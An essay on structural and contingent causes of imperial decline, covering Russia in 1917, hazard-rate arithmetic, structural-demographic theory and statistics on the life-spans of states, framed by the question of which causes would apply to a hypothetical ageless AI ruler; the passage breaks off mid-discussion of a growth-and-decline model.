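# Structural and Contingent Causes of Imperial Decline, and Which Would Apply to an AI Ruler

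## What makes a cause of imperial decline structural or contingent?

An empire is a large, lasting state in which a core society rules other peoples in outlying lands that it won or holds by force. Historians have long argued over why empires decline. Some point to conditions that no ruler chose and few could have changed, such as rivals that grew faster or revenues that fell short of the cost of defence. Others point to particular people and events, like a foolish emperor or a lost battle.

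A structural cause of imperial decline works through lasting conditions, such as population, finance, technology or institutions, and would affect almost any ruler in the same position. A contingent cause is an event that could easily have gone otherwise, such as a ruler's error, a death, a murder or a lost battle. Applying these definitions takes care, partly because "the empire fell" can describe several different events.

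### What ends when an empire ends

The definition of empire given above is close to the one in Crooks and Parsons's *Empires, bureaucracy and the paradox of power*. They offer it only as a working concept, since scholars agree on no single feature shared by everything people have called an empire.

Decline is a lasting loss of power, wealth or territory, either outright or relative to rivals. It rarely affects an entire empire evenly. Bowman (2015), in *Forces and motives that cause the rise and fall of empires*, finds that the east of the Roman Empire and parts of north Africa were still vigorous in the fourth century, while parts of the west were weakening.

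Collapse is faster than decline. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter, quoted in *The risk of climate ruin*, defines it as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Central control breaks down, and there are fewer social ranks and specialised trades. In *What the Bolsheviks and Nazis can teach us about Russia today*, the political scientist Alexander Motyl (2015) uses the word only for a sudden and comprehensive break in the ties between an empire's core and its outlying lands. He calls it decay when an empire loses territory over decades or centuries. Transformation is the broadest term and covers both severe and mild changes. *The human experience of social transformation*, a comparative study in archaeology, uses it rather than "collapse" and treats institutional breakdown and loss of population as separate variables.

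An empire can also lose its territory, its dynasty or its state without losing the other two. Britain gave up nearly all its overseas possessions in the twentieth century but kept its monarchy and government. In China, some changes of dynasty left much of the bureaucracy and the economy in place, as Gao, Ludlow and colleagues (2021) note in *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes*. The date of an ending can also depend on which loss a historian means. Most authorities put the end of the Ming dynasty in 1644, when rebels took Beijing and the emperor killed himself. Others prefer 1662, when a general of the new Qing dynasty executed the last serious Ming claimant. Of the 68 Chinese dynastic collapses that Gao and colleagues list, 44 have at least one alternative date. A cause that explains the end of a ruling family may not explain the loss of provinces, so anyone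 who proposes a cause has to say which ending it explains.

### Distinctions that people run together

Used loosely, "structural" suggests a cause that is impersonal, likely and internal to the state, while "contingent" suggests one that is personal, unlikely and external. These are three separate distinctions, and a cause is often structural in one sense and contingent in another.

A volcanic eruption is both impersonal and accidental, because no person causes it and nothing in the condition of a state makes one more likely in a given year. It can still do political harm. *Volcanic suppression of Nile summer flooding triggers revolt and constrains interstate conflict* links eruptions to poor summer floods on the Nile and to the outbreak of revolts in Egypt under the Ptolemaic dynasty (305–30 BCE).

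The death of a king is a personal event, but it is certain to happen, and only its timing is a matter of chance. A hereditary monarchy will face a succession every few decades for as long as it survives, which makes succession a lasting condition of this form of government.

Whether a cause is structural or contingent also doesn't depend much on whether it starts inside the empire. A neighbour's steady growth over a century is an external cause but a structural one, because any ruler would face it, while a palace murder is internal but contingent, since it might have failed if a guard had stayed awake. The size of a cause doesn't settle the question either. Little (2009) points out in *Many small causes* that Rome might have fallen because of one slow failure of administration or dozens of small, unrelated misfortunes, and that nobody should assume in advance which it was.

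Whether a cause is structural or contingent depends on how easily events could have gone otherwise. Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, treats this as a matter of degree, with an outcome being more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. Similarly, *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* equates inevitability with convergence, where all or most of the paths history could have taken lead to the same outcome. On both views, a contingent event still has causes. An arrow that happens to hit a king has causes, but a slightly different wind would have made it miss.

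### The counterfactual test

These ideas suggest asking whether the outcome would have changed with another plausible ruler, or without the event, if everything else had stayed the same. If it would have, the cause was contingent. If a competent substitute would have come to the same end, the cause was structural because it lay in the ruler's position.

Most academic historians think counterfactuals have little value as evidence, according to *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History* (Maar, 2014). No one can rerun history to test them, but comparing real cases can partly serve the same purpose. The historian A. H. M. Jones, whose argument Eisenstadt recounts in *The Causes of Disintegration and Fall of Empires*, observed that both halves of the Roman Empire suffered from an expensive bureaucracy and a shortage of manpower. Only the western half, where these problems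 were worse and the invasions heavier, broke up. The problems were evidently not enough by themselves to break up an empire, at least at the severity found in the east.

### The fall of the Russian monarchy in 1917

Historians have argued for a century over how this test applies to Russia. Early in 1917, in the third year of the First World War, strikes and bread protests spread through the capital, the garrison mutinied, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated, ending three centuries of Romanov rule. A provisional government took over, and Lenin's Bolsheviks, a revolutionary Marxist party, overthrew it that autumn. The monarchy never returned, but by 1922, as Motyl points out, the Bolsheviks had recovered most of the old empire's territory.

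Haimson (1964), in *The Problem of Social Stability in Urban Russia, 1905-1917 (Part One)*, described two views of whether Russia was heading for revolution before the First World War. Soviet historians saw a revolutionary wave that began to build in 1910–11, grew faster after the massacre at the Lena goldfields in 1912, and had made the country ripe for revolution by the summer of 1914. They argued that the war delayed the revolution, because it helped the authorities suppress Bolshevik organisations and stirred patriotic feeling among workers. Many Western historians saw a society that was becoming more stable after the failed revolution of 1905, with more active local self-government and a labour movement that was moving towards ordinary trade unionism. They argued that without the war Russia would have escaped revolution, or at least the Bolshevik one. Both camps accepted that industry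 had boomed from 1910–11 onwards, but they disagreed about whether the boom was calming the workers or emboldening them.

Haimson thought the picture of a moderate labour movement was accurate only until the spring and summer of 1912. Returning to the subject in *The Problem of Political and Social Stability in Urban Russia* (2000), he described two splits that had opened before the war, one between factory workers and the well-to-do of the cities, and the other between urban society at every level and the officials around the tsar. He cites police reports that 4,000 workers were on strike in Riga on 7 July 1914, in sympathy with a general strike in St Petersburg, and that 38,000 were on strike two days later.

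Stadelmann (2022), in *Structural Problems, Personal Failure or Just Contingency?*, argues instead that the monarchy was reforming itself, slowly but successfully, until the accidents of the war ended the process. The wartime strike figures are consistent with either view. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, gives roughly 35,000 strikers for the first months of fighting in 1914, almost 1.2 million for 1916 and nearly 250,000 for January 1917 alone. The war may have interrupted a revolution, which would explain the low number at the start, or it may have caused one as strikes rose steeply in the years that followed.

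If an abler tsar had replaced Nicholas in 1914, the war, the shortages and the quarrel between court and society would all have remained, though a better politician might have shared power in time. Without the war, the abdication of early 1917 would not have happened. The main dispute is whether the monarchy would then have lasted until 1930. The strikes of 1914 don't resolve this, because they show only that the regime was in trouble, and regimes in trouble often survive. This one had survived in 1905, under the same tsar, when it was losing a war with Japan and nationwide strikes forced him to accept a parliament. In *Historically Inevitable*, a book of counterfactual essays on the revolution, the historian Dominic Lieven asks what would have followed if that earlier crisis had ended in full collapse.

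The case for inevitability therefore looks weak, but Stadelmann's belief that promising developments lay ahead also goes well beyond the evidence. Without the war of 1914, Europe would still have had the alliances and quarrels that produced it, and another war might have started in 1916 or 1920.

### Vulnerability, triggers and hazard

A common compromise is that lasting structural conditions make a state vulnerable, and a contingent event, the trigger, then brings it down soon afterward. CNAS's *The Downside of Imperial Collapse* (2022) explains the fall of the Habsburg and Ottoman empires this way. Both had been decaying for decades, but might have lingered if they had not lost the First World War.

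Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, who have gathered data on more than 150 past crises, argue in *Navigating polycrisis* (2023) that as social pressure builds, a triggering event such as a protest or an assassination becomes more likely and the society becomes less able to recover from one. Gao and colleagues found a related pattern in China, where dynasties that fell after smaller volcanic eruptions tended to fall amid more warfare than those that fell after larger ones. Motyl gives structure more weight in *Imperial Ends* (2001), rejecting theories that rest on rulers' choices and arguing that the structure of empires itself promotes decay.

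Some simple arithmetic makes the compromise precise. Call the chance per year that a state still standing will fall its *hazard*. Then:

hazard = rate of shocks × chance that a shock is fatal

Suppose that a serious shock comes once every 20 years on average, a rate of 0.05 a year, and that one shock in ten is fatal. The hazard of a fatal shock is then 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or half a per cent a year. Now suppose that the state falls into fiscal strain, a lasting gap between what it must spend to survive and what it can raise, and that this raises the chance of a shock being fatal to four in ten. The hazard becomes 0.02, four times as high, although shocks are no more frequent. If the strain also doubles the rate of shocks, as Hoyer and colleagues' argument would allow, the hazard doubles to 0.04.

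A constant hazard *h* gives an expected life of 1/*h* years, for the same reason that a die takes six throws on average to show a six. The hazard of 0.005 gives 200 years and the hazard of 0.02 gives 50. Actual lives vary widely around these averages. At 0.02, half of all states end within about 35 years, while 13 per cent last more than a century. Statistical studies of how long states last address whether real hazards stay constant or rise as a state ages.

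Most states face several dangers at once, and the hazards of separate causes add up. The numbers here are invented:

| Cause | Shocks per year | Chance that a shock is fatal | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed succession | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Foreign war | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| Revolt | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| All three | | | 0.015 |

The expected life of this state is 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Ending disputed successions would lower the hazard to 0.010 and raise the expected life to 100 years, but wars and revolts would remain as dangerous as before. Adding the hazards assumes that the causes act independently. If a king's death also tempts the neighbours to invade, ending disputed successions would prevent some wars as well, and the gain would be larger.

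The same arithmetic narrows the dispute over inevitability. At a constant annual hazard of 0.02, a state has about one chance in 24,000 of lasting 500 years. Its eventual fall is almost certain and therefore structural, but the date is contingent, since a historian who studies its last year may well find an accident without which it would have survived a while longer. On these terms, Stadelmann and his opponents disagree about how likely the next great shock was to be fatal to a Russia that had stayed at peace, and about whether reform was lowering that probability.

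### The hypothetical AI ruler

The same questions apply to an AI ruler, meaning an AI system that itself holds supreme power. None exists, so we have to assume its properties. We assume that it is far better at governing than any human, does not age, and can run as many copies at once, so losing one machine need not end its rule. It is still neither all-knowing nor indestructible, and its copies may disagree with one another. A human who rules by means of AI is a separate case, because that person may have superb advice and tireless officials but will still grow old, die, and need a successor. An AI ruler also differs from a *singleton*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency at the highest level, with no rival able to challenge it. An AI might rule one of several states and face equally capable rivals, and a world government of humans could be a singleton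 without any AI.

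## How do impersonal forces weaken an empire?

Historians and social scientists have described several structural mechanisms that could raise an empire's hazard, its yearly chance of falling. Some depend on the human life cycle because they work through births, deaths and the inheritance of wealth or rank. Others would work much the same way even if people didn't age.

### Rivals that grow faster

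Power among states is relative, so an empire can decline while its people grow richer. The political scientist Robert Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, explained why this happens so often. A rising state expands as long as the next conquest or colony brings in more than it costs. It takes the easiest gains first, so returns fall and expansion eventually stops. From then on, Gilpin argued, the cost of holding the empire's position tends to rise faster than the income that pays for it. A society divides its income between protection, consumption and investment, and as it ages the shares going to protection and consumption tend to grow. The smaller share left for investment slows growth, and younger economies start to catch up.

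The historian Paul Kennedy popularised a similar argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1988). *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux* (Kennedy, 2023) restates his argument that military strength comes from economic strength, which is always shifting because societies grow at different rates and new techniques favour some of them over others.

Suppose that an empire's economy is twice the size of its rival's, and that the empire grows at 2 per cent a year and the rival at 3 per cent. They draw level after *t* years, where:

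2 × (1.02/1.03)^*t* = 1, so *t* = ln 2 / ln(1.03/1.02) ≈ 71 years

By then the empire's economy is four times as large as it was at the start, and its people may never have lived through a bad year. Small differences in growth greatly change how soon the rival catches up. A rival growing at 2.5 per cent a year needs about 142 years, while one growing at 4 per cent needs about 36.

Losing its economic lead harms an empire because its security depends on what its rivals can afford. An empire with twice its rival's output can outspend it two to one on arms while both devote 5 per cent of output to them. Once the rival's economy is as large, the empire has to spend 10 per cent to keep the same advantage, even if the rival still spends only 5.

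The theory's weak point is that growth rates change. In 1988 Kennedy expected productive power to keep shifting from both superpowers towards Japan and China. Within four years the Soviet Union had dissolved, Japan's long expansion had stopped, and American power had risen relative to both. Kennedy accepts that his book might have been badly timed had it come out in 1991, but he still holds to the general argument, and China did rise. Gilpin also allowed for recovery, noting that Britain renewed its economy several times over three centuries before it fell behind in the late 1800s. Differential growth makes it very likely that the ranking of powers will eventually change, but it is little help in predicting which power will lose its place, or when.

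This mechanism doesn't depend on human births, deaths or inheritance. A growing population often makes an economy grow faster, but the economies of two countries of ageless people would still diverge if one country invested or invented more. An empire could decline this way only if there were a sizeable power outside it.

### Neighbours that learn

Rivals grow faster partly because they can copy the leader. An empire trades with its neighbours, fights them, hires their men as soldiers and trains its colonial subjects as clerks and officers, and all of this contact spreads its techniques. The Mongols learned metalworking from the Chinese before they conquered China, and Germanic peoples learned Roman ways of fighting. Gilpin thought a leading power could slow this spread but never stop it for long.

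Copying costs less than inventing, partly because the copier doesn't pay for the inventor's failed attempts. The copier also has less old equipment to scrap and fewer established interests to fight. It can skip whole stages, as the Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky observed of peoples who went straight from bows to rifles. Economists call these the advantages of backwardness, a phrase from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. Lower wages and unused land or minerals often add to them.

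By copying an empire, a neighbour can only catch up with it. To pull ahead, it needs another advantage, and size is a common one. A rival with twice the empire's population matches its total output as soon as it produces half as much per person. According to Gilpin, the historian Arnold Toynbee argued that small, inventive states at the centre of a civilisation repeatedly taught larger ones at its edge and then fell under their power. Macedon and Rome overshadowed the Greek cities in this way, and France and Spain later did the same to the Italian cities. The larger states were close enough to learn from the centre but far enough away to avoid most of its wars.

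The strongest objection to diffusion as a general explanation is that many neighbours don't learn an empire's techniques. Rulers in late imperial China and premodern Japan kept out some advanced weapons because they feared what would happen if the lower orders had them. Gilpin admitted that societies differ greatly in their capacity to learn and that nobody understood why. Modern weapons are also harder to copy than ancient ones because they need an industrial and scientific base. An empire can also keep the benefits for itself by absorbing the places where its techniques spread. China did this by moving settlers and officials into its southern frontier, which the historian Mark Elvin thought was one reason it outlasted Rome.

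Diffusion also doesn't depend on births, deaths or inheritance. One living person can learn a technique from another, from a manual or from a captured machine.

### Commitments that outgrow revenue

Stronger rivals make an empire more expensive to defend. Gilpin listed other reasons why defence costs tend to rise. The best weapons cost more with each generation, soldiers in a rich society expect better pay, and allies contribute less than their share when they know the leading power will defend them anyway. Revenue may stall because the economy has slowed, and new taxes can slow it further. In the seventeenth-century Netherlands, the cost of defence pushed up land taxes, which raised the price of food. Workers then demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods became less competitive.

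Governments that cannot cover their spending with ordinary taxes have usually tried some mix of expedients, including borrowing and tax farming. When they borrow, they use later years' revenue to pay for this year's army. In tax farming, a state sells private contractors the right to collect a tax. The contractors pay an agreed sum and keep whatever else they can extract, so the state gets its money early but loses part of the yield and much of the taxpayers' goodwill.

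Debasement means putting less precious metal in the coinage. A mint that cuts the silver in each coin by a fifth can make 125 coins from the metal that used to make 100, and the ruler spends the extra 25 before prices adjust. Once prices have risen by a quarter, any tax fixed in coin buys a fifth less than before. Inflation can also hide how little a state has gained from heavier taxation. The economic historian Carlo Cipolla, whom Gilpin quotes, reported that revenue from two major Spanish taxes rose more than fivefold between 1504 and 1596. Prices more than tripled over the same years, so the real increase was probably about two-thirds.

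The sociologist Jack Goldstone saw fiscal strain as one part of the reason so many states broke down in the early modern period. His book *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991) covered England, France, the Ottoman Empire and China, and *Demographic Structural Theory* (Goldstone 2017) revisited it after 25 years. His explanation starts with population. When population grows faster than the output of the land, food prices rise. Taxes fixed in money by custom or law lose their value, and at 1 per cent inflation they lose half of it in about 70 years. Armies and officials cost more, so the state borrows, sells land and offices, and tries to impose new taxes. These measures anger the landowners and merchants whose cooperation it needs. At the same time, real wages fall and poor young people crowd into the towns. Goldstone argued that a state breaks down when it is short of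 money, its elites are divided and its people are ready to revolt, all at once.

Fiscal strain can be a result of an empire's breakdown as well as a cause. China's last imperial dynasty, the Qing (1644–1912), took in more than it spent until about 1840, according to *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023). It then spent more than 290 million taels of silver suppressing the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, in which over 20 million people died. Much of the worst strain therefore followed the rebellion. Qing taxes were also lighter than those of Japan or Western Europe, which suggests the state was short of money partly because it was unwilling or unable to tax a large economy. Gilpin found that the cost of war has less of a tendency to outrun national income in the modern world. A persistent deficit weakens a state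 whatever its cause, but it may be a sign of political weakness more than economic exhaustion.

A long war can bankrupt any state, so fiscal strain in general doesn't depend on births, deaths or inheritance. Goldstone's version, however, depends on births, because population growth starts the sequence.

### Too many claimants for power

Goldstone also gave a large role to competition within the elite, an idea the scientist Peter Turchin later developed mathematically. Their approach is called structural-demographic theory. When workers are plentiful and wages are low, landowners and employers prosper. More families can then afford to educate their sons and expect high office for them, but the number of high offices hardly changes. Turchin calls the result elite overproduction. Disappointed claimants are dangerous because they have the education, money and contacts to organise a revolt, which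 poor people could not easily do alone.

Suppose a state has 1,000 senior posts and 2,000 qualified claimants, and the claimants increase by 1.5 per cent a year while the posts stay fixed. After about 47 years (ln 2 / ln 1.015), there are 4,000 claimants, and 3,000 of them have no post, compared with 1,000 at the start. Doubling the number of claimants has therefore tripled the number without a post.

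The Qing examinations for government service show a similar trend. Orlandi and colleagues report that 2,500 candidates sat the metropolitan examination in 1691 and 154 passed. In 1850, 6,000 sat it and 209 passed, so about two and a half times as many failed as in 1691. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping Rebellion, had failed the civil examinations four times. Because the government needed money, it also sold more than 315,000 degrees between 1820 and 1850, which gave still more people a claim to office.

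The theory combines these pressures in a political stress index, written Ψ:

Ψ = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Researchers measure the three terms differently from one country to another. The table compares the American measures in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) with those Orlandi and colleagues used for Qing China.

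| Term | Meaning | United States | Qing China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential | Pressure on ordinary people to join unrest | GDP per head divided by the typical wage × share of people living in cities × share aged 20–29 | People per unit of farmland |
| Elite mobilisation potential | Competition within the elite for income and office | GDP per head divided by average elite income × members of the elite per government post | People per top examination degree awarded |
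| State fiscal distress | Weakness of the state's finances and standing | National debt as a share of GDP × share of people who distrust the government | Budget deficit as a share of revenue |

The terms are multiplied because Goldstone and Turchin think the pressures reinforce one another. If all three double, Ψ rises eightfold, but a state with sound finances may survive a good deal of hunger and resentment. In the American version, elite competition can also rise faster than the number of claimants. If the population, the number of posts and the total income of the elite stay the same, doubling the claimants doubles the number per post and halves the income of each. Elite mobilisation potential therefore quadruples, which would take 47 years in the example above.

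Another equation describes where the claimants come from. Let *e* be the elite as a share of the population, *w* the typical wage relative to GDP per head, and *w*₀ the wage at which as many people leave the elite as join it. Then:

d*e*/d*t* = μ₀(*w*₀ − *w*)/*w*

The constant μ₀ sets how strongly social mobility responds to wages. When wages fall below *w*₀, more of the economy's surplus goes to those at the top and the elite expands.

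In *Secular Cycles*, Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov tested the theory on the agrarian societies of medieval and early modern England and France, Russia, and ancient Rome. They gathered what figures they could on population, incomes, state finances and unrest, and asked whether these rose and fell in the expected order over cycles of two or three centuries. They measured unrest in "instability-years". A rebellion that lasted from 1850 to 1852 adds three, and a second rebellion elsewhere in the same years adds three more. The measure is rough, since a year of local revolt counts as much as a year of the Taiping war.

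Orlandi and colleagues applied the same count to 28 decades of Qing history. Ψ explained about half of the variation in internal war, and its level in one decade helped predict internal war in the next. Droughts, famines and foreign wars had no significant effect in the same tests.

This result is weaker than it looks because it relies on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the researchers could not observe directly. Chinese farmland grew by less than a tenth between 1766 and 1887, and the supply of top degrees did not keep up with the population, which more than tripled between 1700 and 1850. People per unit of land and people per degree therefore both rose mainly because there were more people. Two of the three terms largely repeat the same information, so the test can't easily separate competition within the elite from general population pressure. Orlandi and colleagues found that using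 wages instead of land made little difference, but they had no reliable yearly count of the claimants.

Critics also object that researchers often fit the theory to crises whose dates they already know. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviewed 35 works on structural-demographic theory, of which 16 applied it to a case but only two set out to test it. Most of the applications reported a good fit without specifying what would count as a poor one. The review also cites Lempert, who doubts that anyone can measure the main variables consistently enough to make forecasts.

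In 2010 Turchin predicted that instability in the United States and western Europe would grow over the following decade, although unrest had been falling for years. Because he published the forecast beforehand, it avoids the problem of hindsight. Turchin and Korotayev later found that both riots and anti-government demonstrations had become about ten times as frequent in the United States, with a similar pattern in Britain. This counts in the theory's favour, although Turchin helped to assess his own forecast and most of the American events were peaceful protests. It supports the claim that the index can warn of unrest, but doesn't show that it can predict the fall of a state. *CRISES AVERTED*, by Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, describes a few societies that came under severe pressure but avoided collapse by carrying out reforms in time.

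Elite overproduction, as Goldstone and Turchin describe it, depends on births. Population growth lowers wages and enlarges elite families, whose children inherit their parents' expectations. Deaths matter because they open up posts. If 1,000 officials each serve for 20 years, 50 posts fall vacant every year, but if they serve for 40 years, only 25 do. However, conflict among elites can also arise without these demographic causes. *Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2025) simulates a society with only two kinds of behaviour, in which power attracts more power and members of the elite come into conflict with one another. Neither behaviour involves births, yet long periods of stability alternated with sudden changes of elite.

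### Complexity that stops paying

Joseph Tainter proposed a more general mechanism in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They respond to raids with a standing army, to famine with granaries and inspectors, and to corruption with auditors. Each solution has to be paid for every year. Societies tend to adopt the cheapest and most useful solutions first, so each further addition brings less benefit.

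Suppose every new department costs 10 units a year, and the first prevents losses of 50, the second 25, the third 12 and the fourth 6. The net gain is 40 with one department, 55 with two and 57 with three, but drops to 53 with four. A government may still create the fourth because it faces an urgent problem and the cost is spread over millions of taxpayers. Abolishing an earlier department would bring back the problem it solved. As the gains shrink, the state has less in reserve for a bad harvest or an invasion, and its subjects have less reason to defend it. Tainter argued that many of them could even be better off in a simpler society.

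The theory's main difficulty is that returns are hard to measure. Ancient records give some idea of what an administration cost but very little of what it prevented. A historian may infer that returns had fallen from the fact that the state collapsed, which makes the theory impossible to disprove. Returns can also recover when a society finds new resources or better techniques, and sometimes a state simplifies itself. Tainter later gave the example of the Byzantine Empire in the seventh century, which lost its richest provinces to the Arabs and survived with a cheaper army and administration.

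Tainter's mechanism requires only that new problems keep arising and that the solutions to old ones keep costing money, so it does not depend on births, deaths or inheritance.

### Solidarity that fades

The North African historian Ibn Khaldun gave a much older explanation in his *Muqaddimah* of 1377. He thought political power came from *asabiyya*, the solidarity of a group whose members will fight and die for one another. It is strongest among poor tribes in harsh country, whose members depend on one another to survive, and it lets them conquer richer and softer peoples. The founders of the new dynasty keep their old habits. Their children grow up in cities, and the ruler stops sharing power with his kinsmen. Their grandchildren have never known hardship and expect others to protect them, so the ruler has to hire soldiers and raise taxes to pay them. Eventually another tribe from the desert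 takes over. Ibn Khaldun put the usual life of a dynasty at three generations of about 40 years each, or 120 years.

Similar ideas have appeared in many periods. Cipolla compared empires to families in which one generation makes a fortune, the next keeps it and the third spends it. Gilpin distrusted the moralising that usually comes with such claims but suspected they held some truth, because people in so many declining societies had made the same complaints. Turchin later turned *asabiyya* into a variable in mathematical models of empires. But historians have no good way to measure solidarity except by its results, so they can easily credit the winners with having had more of it. Some dynasties also lasted far longer than 120 years, including the Ottomans, who ruled for more than 600.

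Of all these mechanisms, Ibn Khaldun's depends most on births, deaths and inheritance. Solidarity declines because the people who learned it through hardship die, and their heirs inherit power without having gone through that hardship. The Mamluk sultans of Egypt avoided part of this problem by filling their army with newly bought slave soldiers from the steppe and largely keeping the soldiers' sons out of the ruling elite. Ibn Khaldun, who spent his last two decades under Mamluk rule, admired the system. The state lasted from 1250 to 1517, although rival Mamluk factions overthrew many of its sultans.

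## Do states grow more fragile with age?

Debts, disappointed office-seekers and layers of administration build up over time. If they bring empires down, a state's risk of collapse in any given year should rise with age. If collapse came only from random shocks to states whose strength never changed, that risk would be the same in a state's tenth year as in its three-hundredth. States might even grow sturdier with age. *Theories and Models* recounts the writer Nassim Taleb's idea that each year a human venture survives adds to its expected remaining life.

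The life-spans of empires can test only whether the danger of collapse accumulates with age. A constant risk of collapse wouldn't prove that empires fall by accident, because a structural condition such as an exposed frontier may put a state in equal danger every year.

### Empires that seemed not to age

Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, tested that claim in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011). He used dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled for 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. As Ciliberti (2025) reports in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, their life-spans roughly followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. The share of empires that last at least *t* years is then:

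share = e^(−*t*/220)

A constant hazard produces this distribution. Here the hazard is 1/220 a year, or a little under half a per cent. Half of all empires would end within about 150 years, and one in ten would last more than 500. An empire that had already stood for three centuries would last another 220 years on average, the same as a new one.

Ciliberti repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years and found a mean lifespan of 298 years. If lifespans followed an exponential distribution with that mean, the standard deviation would also be 298 years and the median would be about 207. The actual figures were 310 and 210. Ciliberti suggests that long survival brings no extra safety because an empire's neighbours keep adapting too. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

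Both results show only that a constant hazard fits the data well enough. A gently rising hazard might also fit. According to Isegoria's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Arbesman admitted that more complex equations describe the life-spans more precisely.

### A danger that rises for two centuries

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer et al., 2023) instead found that the hazard in 324 premodern states rose over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. The BBC article *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), by members of the same team, reports the same pattern in 291 polities from Seshat, a databank of past societies. The pattern remained when the team left out dynasties, which often break up over disputed successions.

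A state's risk of ending rises over its first two hundred years and then levels off, and a few states have lasted for millennia. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to the University of Exeter's account of the research, so few people live past 100.

Scheffer and colleagues propose several processes that could wear a state down at this pace, including environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality, and institutions through which a small elite takes wealth from everyone else. They offer these only as candidates, because a list of dates can't show whether a state had exhausted soil or a greedy elite. Tim Lenton, a co-author, adds that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so. If such reforms restored some of a state's lost strength, they might help explain why the hazard levels off.

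### Why the studies disagree

A rise in hazard with age is hard to detect in a small sample. Suppose each state's hazard rises steadily from 0.2 per cent a year at its foundation to 0.6 per cent at age 200. About 45 per cent of states would survive to 200, the same share as under a constant hazard of 0.4 per cent. The gap would be widest at around age 100, when 74 per cent of the ageing states would survive, against 67 per cent of the others. In a sample of 41, that is a difference of three empires, which chance could easily produce. The difference would be about 12 among Ciliberti's 168, which the test he used could still miss, and 23 among 324 states.

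The studies also count states differently. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) describes the data behind the 2023 study. The dataset covers any central institutions that take resources by force from the people of a territory and impose rules on them, provided that they rule more than one city. A state ends when it fully collapses, when its political form changes, or when one elite merely replaces another. Rome's change from republic to empire therefore counts as an end, whereas Ciliberti treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one polity that lasted more than a thousand years. Dividing such a long life into several shorter ones raises the hazard at whatever ages the divisions fall.

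States are also hard to date, as with the Ming. Historians can date the end of the Byzantine Empire to the Ottoman capture of Constantinople in 1453, the crusaders' sack of the city in 1204, or even the Arab conquests of the seventh century. Scheffer and colleagues therefore used both the earliest and the latest credible dates.

That precaution doesn't help with states that are missing altogether. Kemp left out 30 polities because their dates or statehood were too uncertain, including Elam and Venice, two of the five longest-lived in Ciliberti's data. Missing young states are a more serious problem. Kemp required a state to have institutions that could work without the ruler's personal charisma, which may exclude a conqueror's realm that fell apart as soon as he died. A realm that lasted five years is also less likely to leave records. If many early failures are missing, young states will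 look safer than they were, and the hazard will seem to rise with age even if it didn't.

Evidence from modern Africa makes this worry more plausible, because records of short-lived regimes there are much better. *Cliophysics* finds that the failure rate of African regimes often follows a U shape, starting high, falling as the regime settles in, and rising again later. Regimes are not states, and a country can go through several regimes. Still, the high early failure rate is the opposite of what Scheffer and colleagues found for states, which were at low risk when young.

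The pattern also varies with the kind of unit studied. Harper, in *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences*, finds that the danger to ancient civilisations was concentrated in old age. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose life-spans followed a power law, which would mean that a dynasty's risk of ending eventually falls with age. Researchers sometimes choose their cases informally, too. *The Imperial Curve of Large Polities* acknowledges selecting 46 societies "intuitively", with a preference for those whose size could be reconstructed.

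### Weak states fall first

A flat hazard curve can also hide real ageing. Suppose that half of all new states are weak, with a hazard of 1 per cent a year, and half are strong, with a hazard of 0.2 per cent. The average at the start is 0.6 per cent. The weak states fall sooner, so the strong ones make up more and more of those still standing, and the average drops even though no state has changed. Now suppose instead that every state wears out, and that its hazard rises steadily until it has doubled at age 200:

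| Age of the states | Average hazard if no state ages | Average hazard if every state's hazard doubles by 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 0.62% |
| 200 | 0.33% | 0.53% |

In the right-hand column, every surviving state is twice as fragile after two centuries as it was at its founding, yet average fragility has hardly changed. In demography, frailty means an individual's risk of death relative to others in the population. *Frailty or resilience?*, a study of medieval London, warns that hidden differences in frailty affect the whole population's mortality pattern.

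Arbesman's constant hazard is therefore compatible with individual states weakening considerably as they age. So is the levelling-off after two centuries, because many of the weakest states have fallen by then. But if each state's hazard were constant, the average hazard among surviving states could not rise. So if the early rise that Scheffer and colleagues found isn't a product of missing records, individual states became more likely to fall as they aged.

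### The chronophage

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, looked for ageing in the territory that empires held. Their equation is:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − e^(α*t*))

Here *x* is the empire's territory as a share of its peak, and *t* is years since the peak, so *t* is negative before it. The constant *r* is the rate at which the empire would expand if nothing held it back. The term e^(α*t*) is the chronophage, or "time-eater", a burden of administration and coordination that grows by a constant proportion α every year. Long before the peak, this term is close to zero and the empire grows at the rate *r*. At the peak, it equals one and growth stops. After that, the empire shrinks at an increasing rate.

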